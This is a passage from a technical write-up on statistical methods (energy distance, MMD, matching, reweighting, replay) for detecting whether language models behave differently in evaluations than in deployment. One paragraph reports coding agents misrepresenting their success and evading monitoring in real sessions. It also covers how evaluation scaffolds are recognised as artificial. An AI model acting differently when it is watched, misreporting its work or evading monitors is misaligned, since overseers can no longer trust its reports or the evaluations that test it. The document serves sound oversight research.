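An embedding of the whole prompt can cause this problem without anyone noticing. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts, it classified 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of those from production. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production conversations it misclassified came largely from users informally testing the model or seeking help with school assignments. If records were matched on whole-prompt embeddings, these unusual users would supply most of the matches.

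To check for overlap, the evaluator can train a classifier to predict which set a record came from using its description v. If the classifier is almost always right, the evaluator should find out which features it uses. The evaluator should remove features of the frame from the description but must keep features of the task, and must exclude tasks that occur in only one set from the comparison.

It is harder to decide whether format should count as part of the task. Counting it is safer, but it leaves most multiple-choice questions without a counterpart in deployment. If format is left out, the two sets of records overlap again, but the test also detects the ordinary effect of asking for a letter instead of a paragraph.

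### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even with perfect overlap, the data alone cannot settle the question. Lee and colleagues prove this for descriptions and responses that vary continuously, as embeddings do. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every pair of distributions that satisfies the conditional null hypothesis, its power is at most 5% against every possible difference, so it does no better than a test that ignores the data and reports a difference 5% of the time.

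No two records have exactly the same description. Suppose an evaluation response contains a warning and the response to a nearly identical deployment request doesn't. The frame may be responsible, but the model's responses might also depend on the request so intricately that the tiny difference between the two requests explains it. Any finite set of records is compatible with some rule under which the responses depend only on the request.

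The test can have power only if the evaluator excludes such rules, usually by assuming that similar tasks get similar responses. The theorem doesn't apply when tasks are described by a few fixed categories with many records in each. But using categories means assuming that the tasks within each one are interchangeable, which may be just as doubtful.

### Matching tasks and testing within matches

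The simplest remedy extends within-task shuffling from identical tasks to similar ones:

1. Describe every request, and hide which set it came from.
2. Group the 2,000 records by description.
3. Reveal the sets, and drop any group whose records all come from one of them.
4. Compute the energy distance between the evaluation and deployment responses in each group, and add up the results.
5. Shuffle the labels within each group, recompute the sum, and get a p-value as before.

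Groups with only one record from each set add nothing to the test in step 5, for the same reason that whole-task swapping needs a pooled statistic. If most groups are like this, the evaluator should pool the responses here too. If several records come from the same user, the evaluator should move their labels together.

Shuffling also assumes that each record in a group was equally likely to come from the evaluation set. That can fail if the descriptions in a group are only similar. Suppose a group has two records with propensity scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and one of them is from the evaluation set. The probability that it is the first is

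(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.86

so a fair coin would give the wrong null distribution. Moskvichev and colleagues redraw the labels with probabilities calculated in this way, while keeping the number of evaluation labels fixed. They prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the threshold at any sample size if the propensity scores are known. With historical records the evaluator has to estimate them, so the guarantee is only approximate.

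Narrow groups make the tasks more alike but leave fewer records. The evaluator can check whether the groups are narrow enough by running the same two-sample test on the requests, after removing the frame's wording. If the requests differ within groups, a difference in the responses may not be due to the model recognising that it is being evaluated. The evaluator should also report which tasks dropped out, because the result does not cover them.

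### Reweighting by a density ratio

Reweighting keeps all the records but counts some more than others. To make the evaluation records resemble deployment, each one gets the weight

w(v) = share of v in deployment / share of v in evaluation

The weight w(v) is a density ratio, which the evaluator can estimate from the classifier that predicts which set a record came from. With equal numbers of evaluation and deployment records, w(v) = [1 − e(v)] / e(v), where e(v) is the probability that the record came from the evaluation set. In the energy distance, each distance between an evaluation response and a deployment response is multiplied by the evaluation response's weight, and each distance between two evaluation responses is multiplied by both their weights.

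Lee and colleagues apply the weights to an MMD computed on description-response pairs. Without the description, a frame effect on one kind of task could cancel the opposite effect on another.

Large weights are the main danger. A few records can end up determining the result, which the effective sample size measures:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose deployment is 20% coding and 80% chat, and there are 1,000 evaluation records, each with an independent response.

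| Chat share of evaluation records | Weight of a coding record | Weight of a chat record | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 | 2 | 600 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 8 | 155 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 80 | 16 |

In the last row, ten chat records carry 80% of the total weight. Clipping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 87, but it would also reduce chat's share of the total weight to 33%, so most of the difference in prompt mix would return.

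Lee and colleagues simulated descriptions as lists of ten numbers and shifted the response in one group by a fixed amount. At a sample size of 2,000, the weighted MMD test detected the shift every time when they restricted the descriptions to a range that kept the ratio bounded. Without the restriction, it detected the shift 9.4% of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate of 7.0%. The restriction also made the problem easier for a conditional energy test that doesn't use weights, but that test still detected the shift 52.0% of the time without it, compared with 98.8% with it.

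Estimating the ratio also introduces error. Using the same records to estimate the ratio and compute the statistic would bias the test, so Lee and colleagues estimate the ratio on 80% of the records, compute the statistic on the other 20%, and then rotate the roles. On superconductor data with 81 features, several of their tests still had too many false alarms when they estimated the ratio with a simple linear classifier. A more flexible classifier reduced the problem considerably. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so an evaluator should probably reduce the description to a few meaningful features before estimating the ratio.

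### Conditional kernel tests

Conditional kernel tests measure the MMD between the two response distributions at each description and average its square over descriptions. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, do this by comparing each task with the few tasks whose descriptions are closest to it. Let Eᵢ and Dᵢ be the evaluation and deployment responses to task i, and let j be one of its neighbours. With the distance kernel, the contribution of this pair of tasks is

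½[d(Eᵢ, Dⱼ) + d(Eⱼ, Dᵢ) − d(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) − d(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)]

This quantity averages zero if the frame has no effect, however different the two tasks are, and is positive on average if the frame shifts the responses to both tasks in a similar way. Poorly matched neighbours therefore reduce the test's power but don't cause false alarms. Comparing only similar tasks also helps when the frame affects different kinds of task in unrelated ways, because a single pooled energy distance can miss such effects.

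The method needs a response to the same task from both evaluation and deployment, so it can't directly compare separate sets of records. It would suit an evaluator who takes real requests from the deployment logs and runs them again in an evaluation frame.

When the evaluation and deployment records are separate, Moskvichev and colleagues use conditional embeddings. For each description, they predict the average kernel features of the evaluation responses from the evaluation records, relying mostly on records with similar descriptions. They do the same with the deployment records, then average the squared distance between the two predictions over all the descriptions in both sets. To get a p-value, they redraw the evaluation and deployment labels using the propensity scores and repeat the calculation.

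The predictions rely on the average features changing smoothly with v. Where there are few deployment records, the deployment prediction is largely guesswork. Moskvichev and colleagues also propose a version that corrects the predictions using the propensity scores, so that a good model of the propensity can make up for a poor model of the responses, but it also requires overlap. All versions can be slow because computation grows with the cube of the number of records.

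They also vary how much weight the statistic gives to common kinds of description. Giving these more weight reduced power in one simulation and increased it in another, so an evaluator has to choose the weighting in advance or by using records left out of the test.

Yan and Zhang's alternative, which averages a conditional energy distance, also works on separate records, but Chatterjee and colleagues point out that its statistic has a non-negligible bias when the description has more than four dimensions.

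For most comparisons of evaluation and deployment records, matching is the best method to try first. It is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the requests in a group and judge whether they are alike. If hardly any groups contain both kinds of record, the more elaborate methods will also have few comparable records to use.

### Replaying real conversations

It is better to make the records comparable from the start. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does this by reusing real prompts. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next response. Other models search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of 20 known kinds. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.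 *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists Deployment Simulation among OpenAI's current methods.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They were closer to the actual rates in 11 of 20 categories, but did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer in 8.

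GPT-5.2 also classified the replays as evaluations at almost the same rate as production conversations (5.12% and 5.38%). Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.076% of replays and 0.12% of production conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% across six groups of traditional evaluations.

An energy test could use the same design that OpenAI used to compare rates of misbehaviour. If the model that wrote the original response also answers the replay, as it did when Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's serving environment, the evaluator has two responses to an identical conversation and can swap their labels. A second replay with an evaluation cue added would then give a paired comparison on real tasks.

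Agents are harder to replay because their tools may change files or send messages. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the tools' output. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real continuation, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

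Replay covers only the next response, so it misses how users would react to the new model. OpenAI also doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

### Running deployment tasks in an evaluation environment

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took the opposite approach and put real tasks into an artificial environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they started with logs of the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model summarise the task in each session. They then ran these tasks in an evaluation scaffold, software in which another model plays the user and makes up the tools' output. The scaffold copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long conversations.

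Each model was shown one real session and one from the scaffold and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Even that figure may overstate how artificial the scaffold looked, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, while each judging model produced its own scaffold sessions. Opus may have detected differences between the two models' work.

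The same scaffold looked much less realistic when the task was an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. All the models rated these sessions as more evaluation-like than real sessions, and often cited the high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. A better scaffold can reduce suspicion about the environment, but suspicion about the task may be unavoidable when models rarely do such work in deployment.

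They argue that suspicion caused by the task does no harm if deployment contains the same tasks, because the model would be equally suspicious there. This is right, but it requires overlap between evaluation and deployment tasks, and the institute's logs contained few comparable opportunities for sabotage. Matching or reweighting those logs therefore could not show how a model would behave if it had such an opportunity in real use.

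### Comparable decisions in evaluation and production

In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen directly compared models' behaviour in evaluations and in production. They studied long agent tasks in which the model encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They matched evaluations with production situations that test a comparable distinction, which is looser than matching the tasks themselves. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in production.

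Harder or less clear evaluation tasks could produce such a gap without evaluation awareness. Hsu and Arnesen instead favour the explanation that models misjudge what the evaluation is testing. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

In a further experiment, telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. This shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but not how much of the original gap they explain. The correct objective is also a hint about how to succeed, so it would probably help even a model that was not reasoning about evaluations.

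A paired test of these agents that added only "this is an evaluation" might have missed a real gap. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour in peralice's experiment also vaguely described what the benchmark measured. Evaluators should therefore test frames that only label the task as an evaluation separately from frames that state its objective.

### Privacy and access

Privacy rules limit which deployment records even the developer can use. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files. A test on these records covers only that part of deployment, and people who opt out may ask for different things.

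Outsiders usually have no access to deployment logs. Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were still right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time. Outsiders also lack the models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference was not statistically significant.

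Outsiders can also collect their own records, as the UK institute did. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, combined a public dataset with the coding sessions of Transluce, a research organisation, to get 8,600 real sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of these sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Such records can serve as the deployment sample in a comparison, though people who share their sessions may not be typical users.

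The energy test uses only the labels, the groups and the distances between responses, so a developer could in principle release those and keep the conversations private. But an outsider who knows the evaluation texts could use the distances to work out the embeddings of the private responses, and embeddings can reveal much of the original text. The developer could more safely run a test that an outsider specified in advance and publish only the result, but the outsider would then have to trust the developer's records.

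## How many tasks and responses the test needs

A permutation test is valid with any number of responses, but with few of them its power may be barely higher than its false-alarm rate. With four responses per frame, for example, only the smallest possible p-value, 2/70, is below 0.05. A modest effect of the frame will produce that p-value only a little more often than chance does, so the test will nearly always fail to detect the effect.

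In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025), Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Tests that could not detect an anomaly still reported one about 5% of the time, the false-alarm rate the researchers had set.

### Signal and noise

If the frame has no effect, the unbiased energy statistic D̂ averages zero, and its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of responses per frame. If the frame has an effect, D̂ approaches the true energy distance D, and its error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), power in large samples depends mainly on the ratio MMD²/σ, where σ measures the size of this error, so doubling σ reduces power about as much as halving MMD².

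A simpler rule works for weak effects. The chance variation in nD̂ does not depend on n, so nD has to be large enough to stand out from it. The required n is therefore proportional to 1/D. In the painkiller example, responses from the same frame are 0.6 apart on average. If their variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, the large-sample formula implies that 80% power at the 0.05 threshold takes about

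n = 0.49/D

responses per frame. If the responses vary in only one direction, the constant is about 9.4 instead of 0.49. Detecting an energy distance of 0.01 would then take about 49 responses per frame in the first case and 940 in the second. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so they fall somewhere between these extremes.

### Why rare changes are hard to detect

Suppose the deployment frame replaces a fraction ε of the responses with responses from another distribution R, such as answers that omit the warning. By the mixture formula given earlier, D(P, Q) = ε²D(P, R). Putting this into the rule for n gives

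n = c / [ε² D(P, R)]

where c is 0.49 for 100 equal directions. The signal shrinks with the square of ε, while the noise shrinks only like 1/n, so n has to grow like 1/ε². Going from a 10% change to a 1% change multiplies the required number of responses by 100.

An evaluator who knows which behaviour to look for can instead count it with a detector. The table compares the two approaches for a single task. It assumes 100 equal directions, an energy distance of 0.1 between ordinary and changed responses, and a perfect detector for a behaviour that never occurs in the other frame.

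| Share of responses changed | Responses to see it at least once (95% chance) | Responses per frame for a significant difference in counts (80% power) | Responses per frame for the energy test (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 80 | 490 |
| 5% | 59 | 160 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 790 | 49,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,900 | 4,900,000 |

The first column of results follows from (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05. Seeing the behaviour once shows that it can happen in that frame, but not that it is more common there. For a significant difference, the evaluator needs six cases in one frame and none in the other, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. An 80% chance of at least six cases requires about 7.9 expected cases, so the number of responses needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

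Much of the advantage disappears if the detector wrongly flags ordinary responses. If it flags 1% of them, detecting a 1% change takes about 2,400 responses per frame instead of 790, and detecting a 0.1% change takes more than 160,000 instead of 7,900. Once false flags greatly outnumber real cases, the required number of responses again grows like 1/ε².

Theory and simulation both support the comparison. In *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023) show that their kernel test can still have useful power on mixtures of this kind when the changed share shrinks like 1/√n, or equivalently, when n grows like the inverse square of the share. In simulations for *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024), the smallest share of contamination that an MMD test could detect also fell like 1/√n, while for a test that was also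 trained on a sample of the contaminant, it fell almost like 1/n. The MMD test did better when the sample was small and the signal weak, probably because the other test could not learn much from so few examples.

### Experiments with rare anomalies

Grosso and colleagues compared many tests on artificial data with known changes. They tested samples of about 2,000 numbers or 4,000 points in a plane against a reference sample of 20,000. The table gives the power of four methods at a 5% false-alarm rate.

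| What changed | Energy distance | MMD | Nearest-neighbour distance | SparKer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% extra numbers among common values | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.25% extra numbers among very rare values | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1% extra points inside a dense cluster | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| One of four clusters 10% narrower | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The energy test had moderate power against the 4.5% anomaly and almost none against the others. The MMD test did much better in three of the four cases, probably because it combined six bandwidths, while the energy test used only the ordinary Euclidean distance. The gap is larger than in Stone's comparison, where energy and Gaussian tests gave nearly identical results.

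The nearest-neighbour method measures how far each new observation is from the reference sample. It would suit an evaluator who expects a few deployment responses to be unlike anything in the evaluation, but it misses extra responses of a familiar kind. SparKer, Grosso and colleagues' own method, trains a few Gaussian kernels to find regions where one sample has more observations than the other. It was the only method in the table with some power in every row, but was much weaker than MMD when a whole cluster changed shape.

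They also tested SparKer on text. They asked a Llama model to generate lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, mixed these with real lines in samples of 1,000, and embedded each line as 384 numbers. When 5% of the lines came from the model, SparKer detected their presence almost every time. Its power was at least five times that of the methods they compared it with, including MMD, so MMD had at most about 20% power. SparKer also picked out suspicious lines, many of which began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that never appears in the poem. An evaluator could use it to find the responses that a frame has changed. The p-value takes a lot of computation, though, because the kernels have to be retrained for every shuffle or calibration sample.

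### What high-dimensional embeddings cost

An embedding may contain hundreds of numbers, of which the frame affects only a few, and the rest add noise. Suppose the frame shifts only one coordinate, by half a standard deviation, and that all coordinates are independent and equally variable. Comparing the two frames' means on that coordinate takes 63 responses per frame for 80% power. An energy test takes about 325 with 100 coordinates and about 820 with 768, because with this many coordinates it nearly amounts to adding up the squared differences between the means on every coordinate.

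Reddi and colleagues found the same decline in simulations that kept the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension d grew. They consider this a fair comparison because that divergence largely determines how hard it is to tell them apart. When two normal distributions differed by a fixed shift in one coordinate, the power of a Gaussian-kernel test fell with d at every bandwidth they tried. MMD² shrank at least as fast as 1/d, and exponentially in d if the bandwidth was too small.

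Reddi and colleagues question earlier experiments suggesting that kernel tests lose little power in high dimensions. They point out that one such experiment shifted every coordinate, so each added dimension also added evidence. They also object to a theoretical argument for the same belief, which is that the error in estimating MMD² does not grow with the dimension. The test can still lose power because MMD² itself may shrink towards zero.

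High dimensions also limit the kinds of difference that the test can detect. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that the Euclidean energy distance then detects only differences in the means and in the total variance, which is the sum of the coordinates' variances. This happens because, with very many weakly related coordinates, all the distances of a given kind become nearly equal. Let v_P and v_Q be the total variances in the two frames, and μ_P and μ_Q the ordinary means of the embeddings. The squared distance between two evaluation responses averages 2v_P, and nearly every pair is close to that average. Treating the other distances in the same way gives

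D ≈ 2√(v_P + v_Q + |μ_P − μ_Q|²) − √(2v_P) − √(2v_Q)

This approximation depends on no other feature of the distributions. For embeddings of length 1, the total variance is 1 − |μ|², so the means determine it too. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance would then make little practical difference, even though it in principle makes the test sensitive to the whole distribution.

The problem is less severe if the sample is large enough relative to the dimension. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, prove that when the dimension is moderately high, a standardised version of the test can also detect differences in the correlations between coordinates and in finer features. Text embeddings also have correlated coordinates, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. An evaluator can check for the problem by looking at the distances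 between responses to the same prompt. If nearly all of them lie within a few per cent of their average, the test is mostly comparing means.

### Choosing dimensions and kernels

The simplest remedy is to reduce the dimension before running the test. For example, an evaluator could keep 20 principal components, the directions in which the responses vary most. The test stays valid if the evaluator computes the components from all the responses with the frame labels hidden, because shuffling the labels then leaves the components unchanged. With several tasks, subtracting each task's average embedding first keeps the components from mostly describing differences between tasks. The reduction may remove an effect such as a missing warning if that effect is not among the main sources of variation.

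An evaluator who is worried about warnings in particular could find a direction in the embedding space from separate data, for example by deleting the warnings from another batch of answers and averaging the resulting changes in the embeddings. Projecting the test responses onto this direction gives one number per response. This greatly reduces the noise, but the test will miss any change that does not alter that number.

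Another option is to learn the kernel from the responses being compared. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* recommends choosing the kernel with the highest estimated MMD²/σ on a training set, then running the test on independent data. Using the same responses for both steps, and shuffling them only after the kernel is chosen, would produce too many false alarms because the kernel would fit chance differences between the unshuffled samples.

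Chatterjee and Bhattacharya warn that splitting the data can reduce power in small samples. In a speed comparison, *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) used 200 observations per group for methods that split their data and 100 for the others. In the example with 768 coordinates, an evaluator with 824 responses per frame could use half of them to estimate the direction of the shift. The estimate would be so noisy that the chosen direction would capture only about a quarter of the shift. The final test would then need about 1,000 responses per frame but would have only 412. Splitting makes more sense for a simpler choice, such as picking one of five bandwidths.

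Combining several kernels avoids the split. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya compute MMD² with each kernel, then combine the values, accounting for each value's chance variation and the correlations between them. Narrow kernels pick up local differences and wide ones broad differences. In their simulations, the combination had more power across a range of differences and dimensions than single kernels with the median bandwidth.

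A simple version is to compute several statistics for the true labels and for every shuffle, divide each statistic by its standard deviation over all the labelings, and keep the largest value from each labeling. The p-value comes from comparing the largest value under the true labels with the largest value in each shuffle. No further correction for multiple tests is necessary, because every shuffle has as many chances to produce a large value as the true labels do.

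### More tasks or more responses per task

How to divide a budget depends on whether the conclusion should cover only the chosen tasks or the whole pool that they came from. For the whole pool, suppose a judge scores each response 1 if it contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt, and τ the standard deviation of the frame's effect across tasks. With m tasks and r responses per task in each frame, the estimated average effect has variance

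(τ² + 2σ²/r) / m

Extra responses reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both. Suppose σ is 0.45, which is about right for a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time, and τ is 0.15. With 1,000 responses per frame, the smallest average effect detectable with 80% power is as follows.

| Tasks | Responses per task in each frame | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 11.5 percentage points |
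| 50 | 20 | 8.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.8 points |

Most of the gain comes from increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 200. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly concludes that, when training models on human preferences, a fixed budget should go to more prompts rather than more responses per prompt if every response uses the same amount of the budget.

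But writing a good pair of frames and checking that the task is the same in both takes much more effort than drawing another response. If a new task costs as much as C responses, the variance formula implies that the best number of responses per task in each frame is

r = (σ/τ)√C

With these values of σ and τ and C = 100, r is 30. The paper on human preferences also finds that the best number rises more slowly than the cost of a new prompt, although its different assumptions lead to a power of 2/3 instead of a square root.

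Adding tasks can reduce power when the conclusions are only about the chosen tasks. The sum of per-task energy distances includes noise from every task, including tasks where the frame has no effect. Spreading the same number of responses over 20 tasks instead of 5 nearly doubles the energy distance each task must have for the test to detect a difference. An evaluator should therefore leave out tasks on which the model is very unlikely to react to the frame.

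Tasks need not get equal numbers of responses. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, suggests first drawing a few responses to each task, then dividing the rest in proportion to the standard deviation of each task's scores. A task that the model refuses half the time would get about 2.3 times as many of the remaining responses as one it refuses 5% of the time. This division gives the most precise average score, but it would assign few responses to a task that the model always refuses in the first round, even if the model would refuse it less often under a different frame. For a comparison of frames, the first round should include both frames, and each task should get the same number of responses in each.

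### What the running example could detect

The running example has 20 tasks, with 50 responses to each task in each frame. Suppose again that responses to the same prompt are 0.6 apart on average and vary evenly in 100 directions, and that the energy distance between changed and ordinary responses is 0.1. The table gives the share of responses that would have to change for the test to have 80% power.

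| Test | Share that must change |
|---|---|
| Energy test on one task | 31% |
| Sum of energy distances over 20 tasks | 14% on every task |
| Pooled energy distance, if the change shifts every task's responses in the same direction | 7% on every task |
| Count of the behaviour with a perfect detector | 0.8% overall |

Both 20-task energy tests shuffle the labels within tasks. If the frame affects only one of the 20 tasks, it would have to change about two-thirds of that task's responses for the summed test to have the same power. To detect a 1% change on every task, the summed test would need about 9,800 responses per task in each frame, or roughly 390,000 in all, compared with about 1,600 for the count.

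These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the changed responses were at an energy distance of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the shares for the energy tests would be about half as large. If the responses varied mainly in a few directions, the shares would be larger. An evaluator should estimate this distance and how the responses vary before deciding how many responses to collect.

### Planning from a pilot

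The most reliable way to plan the sample size is to simulate the whole test, because the formulas assume large samples and simple patterns of variation. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) describes the basic procedure: draw two samples from known distributions, run the permutation test, repeat many times, and count how often the p-value is at or below the threshold. An evaluator can approximate the unknown response distributions with a pilot.

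A simulation can greatly overstate power if it draws evaluation responses from the pilot's evaluation responses and deployment responses from the pilot's deployment responses. Two sets of 50 responses differ by chance, and with self-pairs included their energy distance averages 0.024 even if the frame has no effect. The simulation would treat this chance difference as real. In the running example, the summed test needs an energy distance of only about 0.002 per task, so the simulation would show nearly 100% power even if the frame had no effect.

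The evaluator can avoid this by starting with one set of responses and adding a known change:

1. Collect about 50 responses to each task in a single frame.
2. Decide on the smallest change worth detecting, such as 10% of answers losing their warning, and make altered copies of the responses.
3. For each task, draw two samples of r responses from the same pilot set, with replacement.
4. In one of the samples, replace 10% of the responses with their altered copies.
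5. Run the planned test, including the shuffling, and record whether p is at or below 0.05.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 500 times. The share of runs that detect the change is the estimated power.
7. Try other values of r and other numbers of tasks until the power is high enough.

If the simulation is run without step 4, the test should detect a difference in no more than about 5% of runs. A higher rate suggests a mistake in the code or the shuffling scheme. With 500 runs, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The evaluator can compute the distances among the pilot responses and their altered copies once and reuse them in every run, so the simulation needs no further calls to the model.

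If the conclusion is meant to cover a pool of tasks, each run should also draw a new set of tasks from the pilot, and the size of the change should vary from task to task. Five pilot tasks are too few to estimate this variation well, so the evaluator should try several plausible amounts of variation. The final test should use new responses, particularly if the evaluator used the pilot to choose an embedding or a kernel.

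### Very large samples

Very large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant. With 49,000 responses per frame, the single-task energy test in the earlier table could detect a difference if 1% of answers had lost a warning. It could do so just as easily if 1% had gained a polite opening sentence, provided that moved the embeddings as far.

An evaluator who can collect such samples should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example by using the energy distance between paraphrases as a reference. A rare but dangerous behaviour could produce a difference smaller than any such threshold, so it needs a separate detector.

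## What a detected or undetected difference shows

Suppose the paired test on the 20 tasks gives p = 0.003. If the shuffling matched the design, this is strong evidence that the frame changed the response distribution for at least one task.

As Gao and colleagues point out, the kernel determines what a rejection means. If the kernel records only whether an answer passes an automatic check, a rejection means that accuracy differs, whereas a rejection with a kernel on embeddings means only that the texts differ somehow. The p-value cannot show whether the model was more careful in the evaluation or in deployment, because the energy distance is the same whichever sample comes first. A rejection is also not evidence of harm, because a politer greeting and a missing warning can move the embeddings equally far.

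A small p-value can come from a small effect, so Rauba and colleagues report the size of a shift separately. Acharyya and colleagues drew 168,700 responses to each version of their question about RA Fisher and got a p-value of practically zero. They describe such results as statistically but not operationally significant.

The result also cannot establish intent. According to *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, no behavioural protocol can prove that a model responded to an evaluation cue in a strong, intentional sense. In the paper's OLMo results, the instruction-tuned model refused more often than the base model by 33.6 points in the evaluation frame, 18.6 points in the deployment frame and 21.8 points in the neutral frame. Burnat and Davidson suspect that the training data contained many refusals of evaluation-style prompts, though they did not examine that data.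 A habit learned this way could produce a small p-value without any attempt to deceive.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sensitive to any change of wording | Paraphrases within each frame | The frame shifts responses no more than a paraphrase does |
| The model knows the benchmark items | New or obscure tasks | The difference nearly disappears on unfamiliar tasks |
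| The model reacts to the deployment label | A neutral frame | Deployment differs from neutral, but evaluation does not |
| The model reacts to the evaluation cue | All of the above, with several wordings of the cue | Evaluation differs from neutral by more than paraphrases do, including on unfamiliar tasks |

If the evaluator compares benchmark records with user records, familiarity can create the whole difference, because the model may have been trained on the benchmark items but not the user prompts. In a paired design, each task is equally familiar under both prompts, so familiarity alone cannot cause a difference. But an evaluation label might affect the model's responses only when the model also recognises the task.

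Burnat and Davidson plan to score each item's familiarity before adding the frames, then check whether the difference persists among the least familiar items. Their pilot did not include this step, and they acknowledge that no practical method can show for certain that a model has never seen an item. Writing new tasks and keeping them private is simpler.

If a difference remains after all these controls, the model's responses probably depend on something the evaluation cues share. To find out why, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or activations.

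### Finding the responses that differ

The witness function scores how typical a response is of one sample rather than the other. For a response x, it is

w(x) = E k(x, X) − E k(x, Y)

where X is an evaluation response and Y a deployment response. With the distance kernel, doubling w and dropping a constant gives

g(x) = E d(x, Y) − E d(x, X)

The score of a response x is its average distance to the deployment responses minus its average distance to the evaluation responses, so a positive score means that x is closer on average to the evaluation responses. The mean score of the evaluation responses minus that of the deployment responses is exactly D. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, likewise describe the MMD statistic as a difference between mean witness values.

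In the earlier example, the model refuses 30% of the time in both frames. In the evaluation frame, it answers with a warning the other 70% of the time. In the deployment frame, it answers with a warning 20% of the time and without one 50% of the time. Suppose two responses of the same kind are 0.2 apart, answers with and without a warning are 0.4 apart, and refusals are 0.9 from either kind of answer.

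| Response | Average distance to deployment responses | Average distance to evaluation responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a warning | 0.51 | 0.41 | +0.10 |
| Refusal | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Answer without a warning | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The mean score is 0.07 in the evaluation frame and −0.03 in the deployment frame, so D is 0.10. An evaluator who sorts the responses by score and reads both ends of the list will find warnings at only one end.

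A bizarre response that is equally far from the evaluation and deployment responses also scores zero on the witness function. In *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, Dorigo (2026) applies this function to particle-physics data and stresses that an outlier may contribute nothing to the difference between two samples, while ordinary-looking observations contribute a lot if one sample has too many of them.

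When averaging a response's distances to its own sample, the evaluator should leave out its distance to itself. That distance is zero, so including it makes the response look more typical of the sample, and the error is largest for outliers. With 50 responses per frame, including it shifts the score by 0.024 for a response that is 1.2 from the others on average, and by 0.012 for one that is 0.6 away.

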